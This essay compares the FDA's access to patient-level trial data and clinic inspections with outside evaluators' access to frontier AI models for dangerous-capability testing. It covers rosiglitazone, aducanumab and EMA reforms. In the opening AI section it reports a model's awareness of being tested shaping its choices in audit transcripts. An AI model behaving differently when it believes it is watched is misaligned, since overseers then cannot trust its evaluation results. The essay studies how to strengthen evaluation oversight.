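# Drug Regulators' Access to Trial Data and Sites Compared with AI Evaluators' Access to Models

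## What a skeptic can doubt about a test result

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may be sold in the United States, it has the maker's results for each patient and the plan that each trial followed, and it can send inspectors to the clinics that took part. Companies that build the most capable AI models also test them for danger and publish the results, but outsiders have mostly had to check those results with much less access. Typically, they get an interface for sending the model questions and reading its answers, over days or weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code leaves open what "appropriate" means in practice. Drug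 regulation is one place to look for an answer, because the FDA has spent decades working out what it needs to see before it believes a company's result.

The sponsor of a drug trial is the company that runs or commissions it. Its counterpart in AI is the developer, which trains and runs the model. An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence. A skeptic is anyone who doubts a published result.

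### What the FDA receives and decides

A clinical trial tests a drug in people under a written plan, the protocol. Early trials are small and are used mostly to find a tolerable dose. The pivotal trial, which matters most for approval, involves 300 to 3,000 volunteers with the disease and lasts one to four years, according to FDA's plain-language guide *Step 3*. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison, such as an inactive pill, and hide the assignments from both patients and doctors. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, a trial is meant to separate the drug's effect from everything else that could make patients seem better, including illness that clears up by itself, the placebo effect, and observers who see what they hope to see.

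The sponsor then files a new drug application, or NDA. eCFR's *§ 314.50 Content and format of an NDA* lists the required contents. The sponsor must report every study of the drug that it sponsored, including controlled trials that it abandoned. It must supply the protocol and statistical analysis for each controlled trial. It must also supply patient-level data, meaning the values recorded for each participant rather than averages and summary tables. The sponsor normally must also send the individual case form for each patient who died or who quit because of a harmful event, even if nobody blames the drug or the patient was on placebo.

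FDA reviewers have six to ten months to review a complete application, according to FDA's *Step 4*. They assess whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. They can reanalyze the data, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The agency then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" declining to approve it, and the sponsor may not market the drug before the approval date. The grounds for refusal in eCFR include denying inspectors adequate access to the sponsor's facilities and records, and omitting a study from the application without explaining why.

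FDA's default requirement for approval used to be two well-controlled trials. Prasad and Makary announced a default of one in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), and FDA's June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains how one trial plus confirmatory evidence can be enough. The draft is not binding, and King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026) cautioned that month that it was not yet in effect. Still, if approval rests on a single trial, any doubt about that trial matters more because there is no second trial to contradict it.

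### What an AI developer tests and publishes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability. Such models can write code, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks with software tools, so developers worry about how they could help someone with bad intentions. In a dangerous-capability test, the tester picks a harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, writes tasks that represent the difficult steps toward it, has the model attempt them, and grades the attempts. The developer then compares the grades and other evidence with a threshold for danger.

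Developers usually publish the outcome in a system card, a document released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model at CB-1 but short of CB-2, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

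Anthropic set those thresholds, ran its own tests, judged the results and decided whether to release the model. It also had METR, an outside research group that evaluates models, test Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's. But a reader of the card can't examine the underlying evidence, as an FDA reviewer can for a drug, and has to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

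### Six doubts

A drug's sponsor might report that its blood-pressure drug prevents strokes and does no serious harm. An AI developer might give its model fifty tasks in breaking into computer networks, set the danger threshold at completing half of them, and report that the model completed fewer. A skeptic can doubt six things about either report: the records, the choice of which results to include, the quality of the test, the analysis, the match between what was tested and what was released, and the editing of the report.

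The records may be false. A clinic that earns a fee for every patient might invent follow-up visits for twenty people who never came back and record them all as healthy. A contractor paid by the developer to grade transcripts could stop reading halfway through and mark the rest as failures. The sponsor or developer may not know this has happened, so even an honest company can publish a false result, and a skeptic who trusts the company can still doubt the records.

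A skeptic can also doubt that the records are complete, even if they are true. The sponsor may have run two trials, found fewer strokes in one and no difference in the other, and reported only the first. The omission matters because, under the FDA draft guidance, a sound trial that rules out any meaningful benefit can call a positive trial into question. Similarly, the developer may have tested the model with six combinations of prompts and software tools, but left out of its report the one with which the model solved 31 of the fifty tasks. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about a model rarely lets a reader tell whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings.

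Even when the records are honest and complete, the test may have been too weak to find anything, or somebody may have run it badly. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in a thousand, the chance that none of 300 patients taking it will have liver failure is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Similarly, if an AI model has a one-in-ten chance of finishing a task on each try, a developer who runs the task once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail. With twenty independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

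A weak test affects a drug sponsor and an AI developer differently. A sponsor has to show that its drug works, and a weak trial will probably fail to show it, so the weakness hurts the sponsor. But a weak trial also finds fewer side effects, which makes the drug look safer. A weak test always helps a developer in this second way when the developer wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

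Bad conduct can also spoil a test, whatever its size. The FDA's draft guidance gives the example of a drug whose effects are so noticeable that patients work out who is taking it, which ruins a measure like how far they can walk in six minutes. A similar problem arises when a model can tell that it is being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own finding that, in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavior, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how far this changed the behavior, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

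A skeptic can also suspect that the analysis was slanted. Drug statisticians commonly accept a result as positive if a useless drug would produce it by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. If a sponsor measures twenty unrelated outcomes and picks the best one afterwards, a useless drug has about a 40% chance of passing on at least one, which is one reason the FDA wants the sponsor to fix the main analysis beforehand. An AI developer can also change its analysis after seeing the results. Suppose its model solves 26 of the fifty tasks, or 52%, which is above the threshold. Staff then decide that three of the solved tasks were unrealistic and drop them, so the report gives 23 of 47, or 49%, which is below it.

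The product tested may differ from the product released. A drug trial may have used tablets from a small pilot plant, while the factory's tablets dissolve more slowly and deliver less of the drug. Partly for this reason, the FDA can ask for samples of the product that the sponsor proposes to sell, enough to run each quality test three times. Similarly, an AI developer may have tested a version from August, then trained it for another month, connected it to a web browser and released the result. The same model can also be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that apply for access, so a test of what Fable will do for a user doesn't establish what Mythos will do.

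Somebody may also have edited the report before publication. Suppose university doctors run a drug trial under a contract that lets the sponsor review their paper, and a paragraph on fainting is cut during that review. The cut misleads doctors who read the paper, but not the FDA, which has the underlying data. An AI developer may hold a redaction right, which is a contractual right to remove non-public information from an evaluator's report before publication. If the evaluator writes that it had four days and could not give the model any tools, the developer could strike that sentence as confidential, and there may be no regulator with the information needed to notice the omission.

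### Hidden danger and inflated danger

Some skeptics of AI tests think a model is more dangerous than its developer admits, while others think the danger is hype. Charnock and colleagues argue that expanding access can reduce both false negatives, where the test misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where the evaluators overestimate the ability. That seems right, but reducing the two errors will sometimes require different kinds of access.

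A skeptic who suspects hidden danger will mostly question missing results and weak tests, asking, for example, whether the developer stopped after one try or counted a refusal as an inability. Other skeptics suspect that the danger is exaggerated, since alarming results can make a model look powerful and bring attention to whoever publishes them. They care much less about whether the test was strong enough, and ask instead whether the task description revealed the password, whether the network had ordinary defenses, how many failed attempts went unreported, and whether the grader was generous. Similarly, in a drug trial that compares a sponsor's product with an older drug, giving the older drug at too high a dose makes it look more dangerous than it is.

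Reported successes and reported failures also require different evidence. If a developer reports that its model broke into a network, the full log of that run and the task instructions mostly settle the matter, because one genuine success proves the ability. The log of a reported failure is less conclusive. It can show that the run was botched, but it can't rule out that somebody else with better prompts or more tries would have succeeded. To answer a skeptic who suspects hidden danger, an evaluator has to be able to test the model directly.

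Skeptics worried about hidden danger and those worried about hype can also disagree about which version of a model to test. Anthropic measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign by testing a helpful-only model, a variant with reduced safety training that is less likely to refuse. This is the better choice for skeptics worried about hidden danger, because refusals can't be mistaken for inability. Those worried about hype can object that the score is for a model ordinary customers can't use.

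### Elicitation and the four kinds of access

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance, including the prompts, tools, training and number of attempts used. Two testers can give the same model the same fifty tasks and get very different scores because one put more effort into elicitation. How much an evaluator can do depends partly on access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual terms for describing that access.

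With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), and can train the model further to see what abilities emerge. Outside-the-box access covers training details, internal test results, logs, documents and staff.

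Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds of access. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, an evaluator with full white-box access still can't review the developer's methods or training data, and one with only outside-the-box access can't query the model. The FDA has something like both, since it can get samples of the drug and a description of how the sponsor makes it, along with the trial files. Black-box access also varies considerably. Charnock and colleagues include in it the use of a helpful-only model and sometimes a view of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Either can make a test much more informative.

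An evaluator with black-box access and enough time can run a stronger test than the developer did, but cannot find out whether the developer tried six combinations of prompts and tools and reported only five. Internal records could show that, but not what the model might do if a more skilled evaluator tested it. Any form of access, to a drug trial or to a model, should therefore be judged by which of the six doubts it removes.

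## Reanalyzing a drug trial from patient-level data

An FDA reviewer who distrusts a sponsor's analysis can run a different one. The sponsor must submit patient-level data in a form that statistical software can read, so the reviewer can check the arithmetic, put excluded patients back in, or count a doubtful death differently, and see whether the result holds. Reanalysis is a strong check on a slanted analysis and helps expose missing results. It helps much less when the trial itself was run badly, as a long dispute over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone showed.

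### What the sponsor hands over

The regulation in eCFR distinguishes tabulations, which are tables of the recorded values for every patient in a study, from case report forms, on which clinic staff record one patient's visits, test results and harmful events. Sponsors must submit tabulations for all their controlled trials in phases 2 and 3 (the mid-sized and large trials that test whether the drug works) and for the earliest trials in people, plus tabulated safety data from their other clinical studies. They can omit a table only if the FDA agrees in advance that it has no bearing on safety or effectiveness.

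Case report forms are bulkier, so sponsors must routinely submit them only for patients who died or dropped out because of an adverse event. The head of the reviewing division can demand any others needed for the review, and a sponsor that takes more than 30 days to provide them risks a longer review. Four months after filing, the sponsor must also send a safety update that includes the forms for any more patients who died or dropped out for this reason.

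Under the FDA's guidance on standardized study data, sponsors must use standard electronic formats for data from studies that began after December 17, 2016. A reanalysis relies mainly on two of these formats, SDTM and ADaM. SDTM holds the data roughly as the clinics collected them, with a row for each blood test or hospital admission. ADaM holds the data as the sponsor arranged them for analysis, with entries such as the number of days until a patient's first stroke.

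With both the collected data and the analysis file, a reviewer can trace a result back toward the patient. Suppose the analysis file lists a woman as having had no stroke, but the collected data include a hospital admission for sudden weakness on her left side. A reviewer with only the analysis file would see no sign of a problem. In its technical guide for study data, the FDA also asks sponsors for the programs that produced their analysis files and their main results on effectiveness, so a reviewer can see how the sponsor got from the collected data to the analysis file.

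Reviewers also need to know what the sponsor originally planned. The protocol states the main outcome, and the statistical analysis plan sets out which patients the sponsor will count, how it will handle dropouts, and which statistical test it will use. If the published main outcome differs from the one in the protocol, the reviewer can use the original one. The FDA often has the protocol years before the results, because a sponsor generally needs the agency's permission to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States and must file its protocols to get it. The agency therefore knows about many trials that a sponsor might later prefer not to report, though it may not get this early notice of trials run entirely abroad.

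### How the review proceeds

The FDA spends the first 60 days deciding whether an application is complete enough to review. By day 74 it writes to the sponsor about any problems it has found. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the standard ten-month review period starts after the first 60 days, so the whole process takes about a year, or about eight months for a priority drug. Reviewers discuss their findings with each other around the middle of the process and meet the sponsor again toward the end. The agency may also ask a committee of outside advisers to discuss the evidence in public and vote on it.

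The medical reviewer, usually a physician, looks at whether patients met the entry criteria, what else they were taking, and how the sponsor explained deaths and serious harms. The statistical reviewer reruns the main analysis and tries other reasonable ones. In the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), Jay Siegel, then a senior FDA official, described four tools that reviewers use to audit a trial on paper. They check whether the trial followed its protocol and whether the data are consistent, for example between clinics or between the start and end of a long trial. They also question clinical judgments, such as the cause of a death, and work with field inspectors, who compare the data with the original records at the clinics.

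Siegel also says that reviewers read a trial more closely when patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, or when the trial was meant to show that two drugs are equivalent. Sloppy work makes an equivalence trial more likely to succeed. If half the patients stop taking their pills, the two groups will become more alike, and the drugs will look equally safe even if they aren't.

Medical and statistical reviewers frequently spent half or more of their time on an application checking whether the data were valid, according to a 1999 estimate by the Institute of Medicine. That was before standard electronic formats, and the share may well have changed since. But the estimate suggests that an agency with complete access still needs many skilled people to use that access.

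Reviewers often change the sponsor's analysis as well as repeat it. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived page from an FDA handbook, gives two typical reasons. A medical reviewer may want results for a group of patients that the sponsor didn't analyze separately, or may disagree with the sponsor about which patients should count. If the new analysis gives a different answer, the medical reviewer is likely to ask the statistician to redo the analysis too.

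A made-up example shows how much the second kind of disagreement can matter. A sponsor gives 200 patients a drug and 200 a placebo. Thirty patients quit the drug early and ten quit the placebo, and the sponsor leaves all forty out of the analysis. Of the rest, 90 of 170 improved on the drug (53%) and 76 of 190 on the placebo (40%). An ineffective drug would produce a gap at least that large in its favor less than 1% of the time, so the trial passes the usual 2.5% standard.

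The reviewer thinks that a drug has not helped people who quit it early, and so counts all forty as failures. By that count, 45% improved on the drug and 38% on the placebo. A drug with no effect would do that well about 8% of the time, so the trial fails. Nobody has falsified anything, but a reader who had only the sponsor's percentages could not have done the reviewer's calculation.

Each reviewer writes conclusions and a recommendation, and a division or office director weighs them and decides. Reviewers can disagree with one another, and the director can overrule any of them.

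### Recounting the heart attacks in RECORD

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled the results of 42 mostly short trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug. The best available evidence against this finding came from RECORD, a large trial that had randomly assigned 4,447 patients either to rosiglitazone with an older diabetes drug or to two older drugs together. It found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, although it couldn't rule out an increase in heart attacks.

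RECORD was open-label, meaning that patients and their doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. To limit the resulting bias, a committee of physicians who did not know which treatment each patient received adjudicated the reported events, deciding which counted as heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. But the committee could judge only the cases that reached it. If a doctor who trusted rosiglitazone failed to report a patient's admission for chest pain, the committee could not correct the omission.

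In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, a medical reviewer at the FDA, read individual case report forms from the trial and reported that cardiovascular events had been missed or mishandled in ways that favored rosiglitazone. He could not have found this from summary tables. After a two-day advisory meeting that July, European regulators took the drug off the market and the FDA severely restricted its use, according to NEJM (2013). The FDA also made GlaxoSmithKline commission an independent readjudication, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute conducted.

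*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how Duke reanalyzed the trial. A computer program scanned the original data for anything that might indicate a death, heart attack or stroke, and Duke's staff read the forms, including the free-text notes, for cases the program had missed. This produced 2,911 suspected events, of which 2,210 remained after staff removed duplicates and false alarms. Staff blacked out information about which drug each patient took, and two physicians judged each case independently. If they disagreed, a larger group decided. The search was much wider than the original committee's review, which covered only deaths and hospital admissions.

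The table compares the two counts, using RECORD's own definitions of each event. The hazard ratio is the rate of an event on rosiglitazone divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a number above 1 means the rate was higher on rosiglitazone. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, which roughly shows how far chance alone could have moved the estimate.

| Outcome | Original events (rosiglitazone / comparison) | Original hazard ratio | Duke events (rosiglitazone / comparison) | Duke hazard ratio |
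|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 154 / 165 | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181 / 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death | 60 / 71 | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88 / 96 | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Heart attack | 64 / 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 / 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 / 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 / 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from any cause | 136 / 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 / 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

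Duke counted 53 more cardiovascular or unexplained deaths than the original committee had, an increase of 40%. The original committee had classified most of these deaths differently, and the files contained little information about them. Of the 53, 28 were in the rosiglitazone group and 25 in the comparison group, so the ratio of deaths between the groups barely changed. Duke also counted four more heart attacks in each group. The original count had been incomplete, as the critics suspected, but this evidence suggests that the omissions had not hidden a large difference between the drugs.

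The heart attack estimate still allowed for a rate up to 59% higher on rosiglitazone, because the trial had too few heart attacks for a more precise estimate. Duke's physicians thought they had enough information to classify only 45.5% of the deaths. Follow-up for the combined outcome was complete for 83.3% of patients, and rereading the records could not reveal chest pain that no clinic had written down. Skeptics might also object that GlaxoSmithKline paid for the work and that members of RECORD's steering committee helped write the paper, although Mahaffey and colleagues report that neither group changed any of its decisions when the two compared their results.

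The FDA took the new count to its advisers in June 2013. They were persuaded that RECORD's findings were reliable but remained uncertain about the drug's risk to the heart, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*. Most voted to loosen or lift the restrictions, but five voted to keep them and one voted to take the drug off the market, according to Drug Topics' *FDA advisers recommend easing Avandia restrictions*. Later that year the FDA dropped its limits on who could distribute the drug and required training for prescribers instead. A poll of the FDA reviewers who took part in the June meeting had favored ending the special program altogether, which the agency did in 2015.

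One reviewer's access to case forms led to a serious challenge to a sponsor's trial and, three years later, to a recount that largely supported the trial. Skeptics who suspected hidden danger and those who thought the danger was exaggerated both had evidence they could check. The published article alone probably wouldn't have given either side enough to do this.

### Why the data did not settle aducanumab

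Biogen developed aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that clears clumps of the protein amyloid from the brain. It ran two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. Both measured decline over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Biogen stopped both trials early, in March 2019, because an interim analysis had predicted they would fail.

More data had come in by then, and when Biogen analyzed the larger set, the two trials gave conflicting results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points (22%) less than those on placebo, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo.

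Biogen attributed the trials' different results to a dosing change. While the trials were running, it had raised the dose for patients with a gene variant that makes one side effect more likely. ENGAGE had started earlier, so fewer of its patients received the full dose for long. Patients who joined ENGAGE after the change seemed to do better, which suggested that EMERGE was more accurate. The FDA's clinical reviewers found this explanation largely convincing.

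The FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, had the same files and disagreed. Biogen had picked out those later patients after seeing that ENGAGE had failed, and such a search often finds a group that did well by chance. The low dose had also done better than the high dose in ENGAGE, which counts against the theory that patients needed more of the drug. Massie thought the two trials contradicted each other and that nothing in the data justified discarding the one that failed.

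In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug worked. The advisers worked from a briefing document that included both the favorable assessment and Massie's dissent, rather than from the patient-level files. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, but on a different basis, called accelerated approval. This allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measurement was amyloid in the brain, which the drug had clearly reduced in both trials. Three of the advisers resigned. That December, the European regulator's committee recommended refusing the drug.

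The disagreement was over how to treat two conflicting trials, whether an explanation found afterwards should count, and whether less amyloid means slower dementia. Hardly anyone accused Biogen of hiding patients or inventing results. Having every patient's values couldn't resolve the disagreement, but it allowed Massie to write a detailed dissent from inside the agency and outsiders to see exactly where the reviewers disagreed. The FDA required a new trial as a condition of approval, which might have settled the matter, but Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and stopped the trial before it could.

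### The European regulator's late start

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has long worked with much less data. According to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*, its committee for human medicines bases its assessments mainly on the sponsor's summaries and study reports, which come in a format that does not allow further analysis. When assessors want an analysis the sponsor did not include, they typically ask the sponsor to do it.

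The EMA had the legal power to get the data all along. Rueckbeil (2024) explained to patients' and doctors' groups in *Clinical trials raw data pilot* that the committee does not receive patient-level datasets by default but can request them. Practice in the United States differs partly out of habit. An international guideline on trial reports lets each regulator decide whether sponsors send the patient listings and case forms at the outset or only on request. When the FDA announced that guideline in the 1990s, it told sponsors to send them at the outset unless its reviewers agreed otherwise.

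In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which sponsors could volunteer their datasets. By the end of 2023 it covered five applications, and EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports what participants thought. Of those surveyed, 83% saw some added value for the assessment, and 93% saw a benefit for choosing which clinics to inspect. Participants said the data revealed things the summaries did not, and that assessors could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the sponsor and waiting. They thought the value was greatest for complicated applications and for drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweigh their risks. These are opinions from participants in a small pilot, so they are weak evidence about how much decisions would improve.

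According to the same report, the national agencies that do much of the EMA's assessment work needed more statistical programmers and biostatisticians, and many of their staff knew little about the standard data formats. An agency that has relied on sponsors' analyses for decades doesn't necessarily have staff who can do their own.

Thirteen applications had entered the pilot by December 2025, all with data that sponsors provided voluntarily, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). The pilot runs until the end of 2026, after which a new law is due to take over. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in April, describe a requirement to submit electronic trial data with most first-time applications for EU-wide approval. Regulators will be able to choose how much of the data to analyze and for what purpose, so the EMA will probably not reanalyze every trial. The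 EU published the law on December 3, 2026, but most of it will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Until then, European assessors will generally have patient-level data only when a sponsor offers it or the committee requests it.

### Comparing FDA reviews with journal articles

If the FDA's access matters, its conclusions should sometimes differ from what sponsors publish. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and colleagues tested this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial.

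The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, presented 11 as positive, and presented only 3 as negative or questionable. A doctor who read all the published articles would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA had judged 51% positive. The drugs' average benefit over placebo also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

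The FDA's count was better for two reasons. Sponsors had to report their trials to the agency whatever the results, so its files included the 22 unpublished trials. The reviewers also judged each trial by the main outcome and method in its protocol, whereas some of the articles featured a different analysis with a more favorable result.

The gap is sometimes smaller. In 2012 Turner and colleagues made the same comparison for eight antipsychotics and found that four of 24 trials had gone unpublished, but the drugs' apparent benefit was only about 8% larger in the journals, a difference that could have been chance. In 2022 Turner, Cipriani and colleagues published an update on antidepressants, covering 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were in journals. Of the other 15, seven were reported accurately, two were reported as positive and six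 were unpublished. That is a clear improvement on the earlier antidepressant trials, where only three of 36 were reported accurately. Still, more than half of the unsuccessful trials were missing or misleadingly reported, when the law already required sponsors to register many of their trials publicly.

These studies show that a regulator with every trial and protocol sees noticeably less favorable results than a careful reader of the literature. They can't establish whether the FDA judged a particular trial correctly.

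### Trials the FDA cannot rerun

A reanalysis can use only the data collected in the sponsor's trial. The sponsor chose the patients, the dose, the comparison drug and the length of follow-up, and the FDA does not normally run its own trial to check the results. The agency can comment on the protocol beforehand, refuse approval, or require another study, but the sponsor will usually run that study too. If a trial enrolled nobody over 75, reanalysis cannot show how the drug affects that group. If it stopped after six months, reanalysis cannot detect a harm that takes two years to appear. Repeating a large drug trial takes years and exposes hundreds or thousands of people to risk, whereas an evaluator with adequate access to an AI model could often repeat a test in days.

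Patient-level data can also be complete, consistent and false, and the reviewer's software will process invented patients the same way as real ones. Comparing data across clinics may expose a careless forger, whose patients all have suspiciously similar blood pressure, but a competent one could go undetected. Someone has to visit the clinic and look at the charts to find out whether the patients existed.

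Outsiders mostly have to rely on the FDA's account of the data. The agency publishes its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves, which made the work of Turner's group possible, but confidentiality rules keep most of the underlying patient-level data from the public. Some sponsors share datasets with researchers who apply for them, on conditions that the sponsors help set. A doctor who thinks that Massie was right about aducanumab, or that Duke misjudged the deaths in RECORD, can read their reasoning in detail but generally can't rerun their analyses without permission.

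## Inspecting the places where a trial was run

The FDA inspects clinics through its Bioresearch Monitoring program (BIMO), which covers research on drugs, vaccines, medical devices and the agency's other products. An inspector typically spends several days at a site. The program has broad legal powers but few inspectors, and it visits only a small share of sites. Its effectiveness therefore depends heavily on which sites it picks and on how clinics behave when they know they might be picked.

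### The power to enter and copy

Federal law lets FDA staff enter the places where regulated research happens and inspect and copy the records. In 2022 Congress spelled out how this applies to research sites. According to FDA's final guidance, *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025), inspectors can see information about how a study was conducted, its results and its analysis. They can also use the computer systems that hold or process the data. These systems often keep an audit trail, a log of who changed an entry and when. For example, an inspector could see that someone lowered thirty blood-pressure readings the night before the clinic sent in its data, and ask for an explanation.

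The FDA can inspect everyone with a substantial part in a trial. It mainly inspects clinical investigators, usually physicians, who each run the trial at one site. It also inspects sponsors, the institutional review boards that approve trials on ethical grounds, and the contract research organizations that sponsors hire to run parts of their trials. A sponsor therefore can't keep its records from inspectors by hiring a contractor. Inspectors also go abroad, mostly when a foreign trial is critical to an application.

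The FDA usually announces a visit so that the right people and records will be there. It can arrive unannounced if a warning might affect what inspectors find. A clinic can't delay a visit by ignoring the announcement. Inspections must take place at reasonable times and within reasonable limits. Legal protection for trade secrets mainly restricts what the FDA may disclose afterwards.

Refusing inspectors entry or access to records is a crime under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offense, and the FDA can ask a court for a warrant. The more serious threat to a sponsor is probably commercial, because the FDA can also reject its application if access is denied. American criminal law is less of a threat to a clinic in another country. But under its regulations, the FDA accepts a foreign trial conducted outside its permission system only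 if inspectors can check the data on site when they need to. A foreign clinic that turns them away may make its data useless to the sponsor that paid for the data.

### What an inspector compares with what

According to an older FDA manual for these visits, from about 2008, headquarters sends the inspector the trial's protocol and data tables, and sometimes a sampling plan that sets how many patients' records to check. The inspector can then trace a patient's data from the source records, such as a hospital chart or laboratory printout, to the case report form that the clinic filled in, and then to the data that the sponsor sent to the FDA.

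Suppose a chart records that a patient fainted. If the case report form doesn't mention it, the clinic left it out. If the form mentions it but the sponsor's data don't, the event was dropped from the record after the form left the clinic, and the inspector has a reason to look at the sponsor. A reviewer with only the sponsor's data couldn't tell in either case that the patient had fainted.

Inspectors also talk to staff. In an earlier information sheet, the FDA tells them to find out who checked that patients were eligible, who obtained their consent and who collected reports of harm, and whether the ethics board approved the protocol before the trial began. Inspectors check the drug supply too. If a clinic reports that 30 patients each took 90 pills, but it received only 1,500 pills, the patients cannot have taken all the pills reported.

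Even at a site that has a problem, an inspector who checks only some of the charts can miss it. If a site with 40 patients invented two of them, a random sample of ten charts has about a 44% chance of including at least one invented patient. If the site invented 20, the chance is above 99.9%, but in either case the inspector still has to recognize that the chart is forged.

The FDA can also do some of this work from a distance. A remote regulatory assessment may involve requests for documents, video calls with staff or a live video tour. A law passed in late 2022 lets the agency require research sites to hand over records before an inspection or instead of one. But taking part by video was still voluntary when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its report *Clinical Research* (2024).

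GAO interviewed 15 of the roughly 100 BIMO inspectors. Nine preferred in-person visits and none preferred remote work. Seven said that getting and reading the documents could take at least as long as a visit. Some pointed out that the delay between a request and the reply gives a site time to edit documents or create new ones. Two thought remote checks suited ethics boards, whose inspections involve a standard set of papers. These interviews can't represent every inspector, but the objection about delay seems hard to answer when the concern is detecting forgery.

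### What follows a bad finding

At the end of a visit, the inspector discusses the findings with the site's managers. If conditions look objectionable, the inspector also gives them a Form 483, a written list of observations. According to FDA slides, 22% of inspected clinical investigators received one in fiscal year 2020. The site has no legal duty to reply, but if a reply arrives within 15 business days, the FDA generally considers it before deciding what to do.

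FDA officials then place the inspection in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the inspector found no significant problems. "Voluntary action indicated" means the inspector found problems that the agency will leave the site to correct. "Official action indicated" means the problems were serious enough for the agency to act.

That action is often a warning letter, which the FDA publishes with redactions. A clinical investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false data can lose the right to receive experimental products, which ends that person's work on trials supporting FDA applications. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. In *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites*, Weinman, Peloquin and DeLalio describe a doctor and a site director who fabricated data in a children's asthma trial and were sentenced in 2021 to 63 and 30 months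 in prison.

The inspector recommends a class, but reviewers at headquarters can change it. From fiscal 2012 through 2020, inspectors of drug research recommended the most serious class 381 times, and reviewers downgraded 223 of those recommendations, or 59%. Many of the inspectors GAO interviewed found the downgrades frustrating. FDA officials replied that a clinic may later find a missing document, or that a vaguely worded protocol may have allowed what the clinic did.

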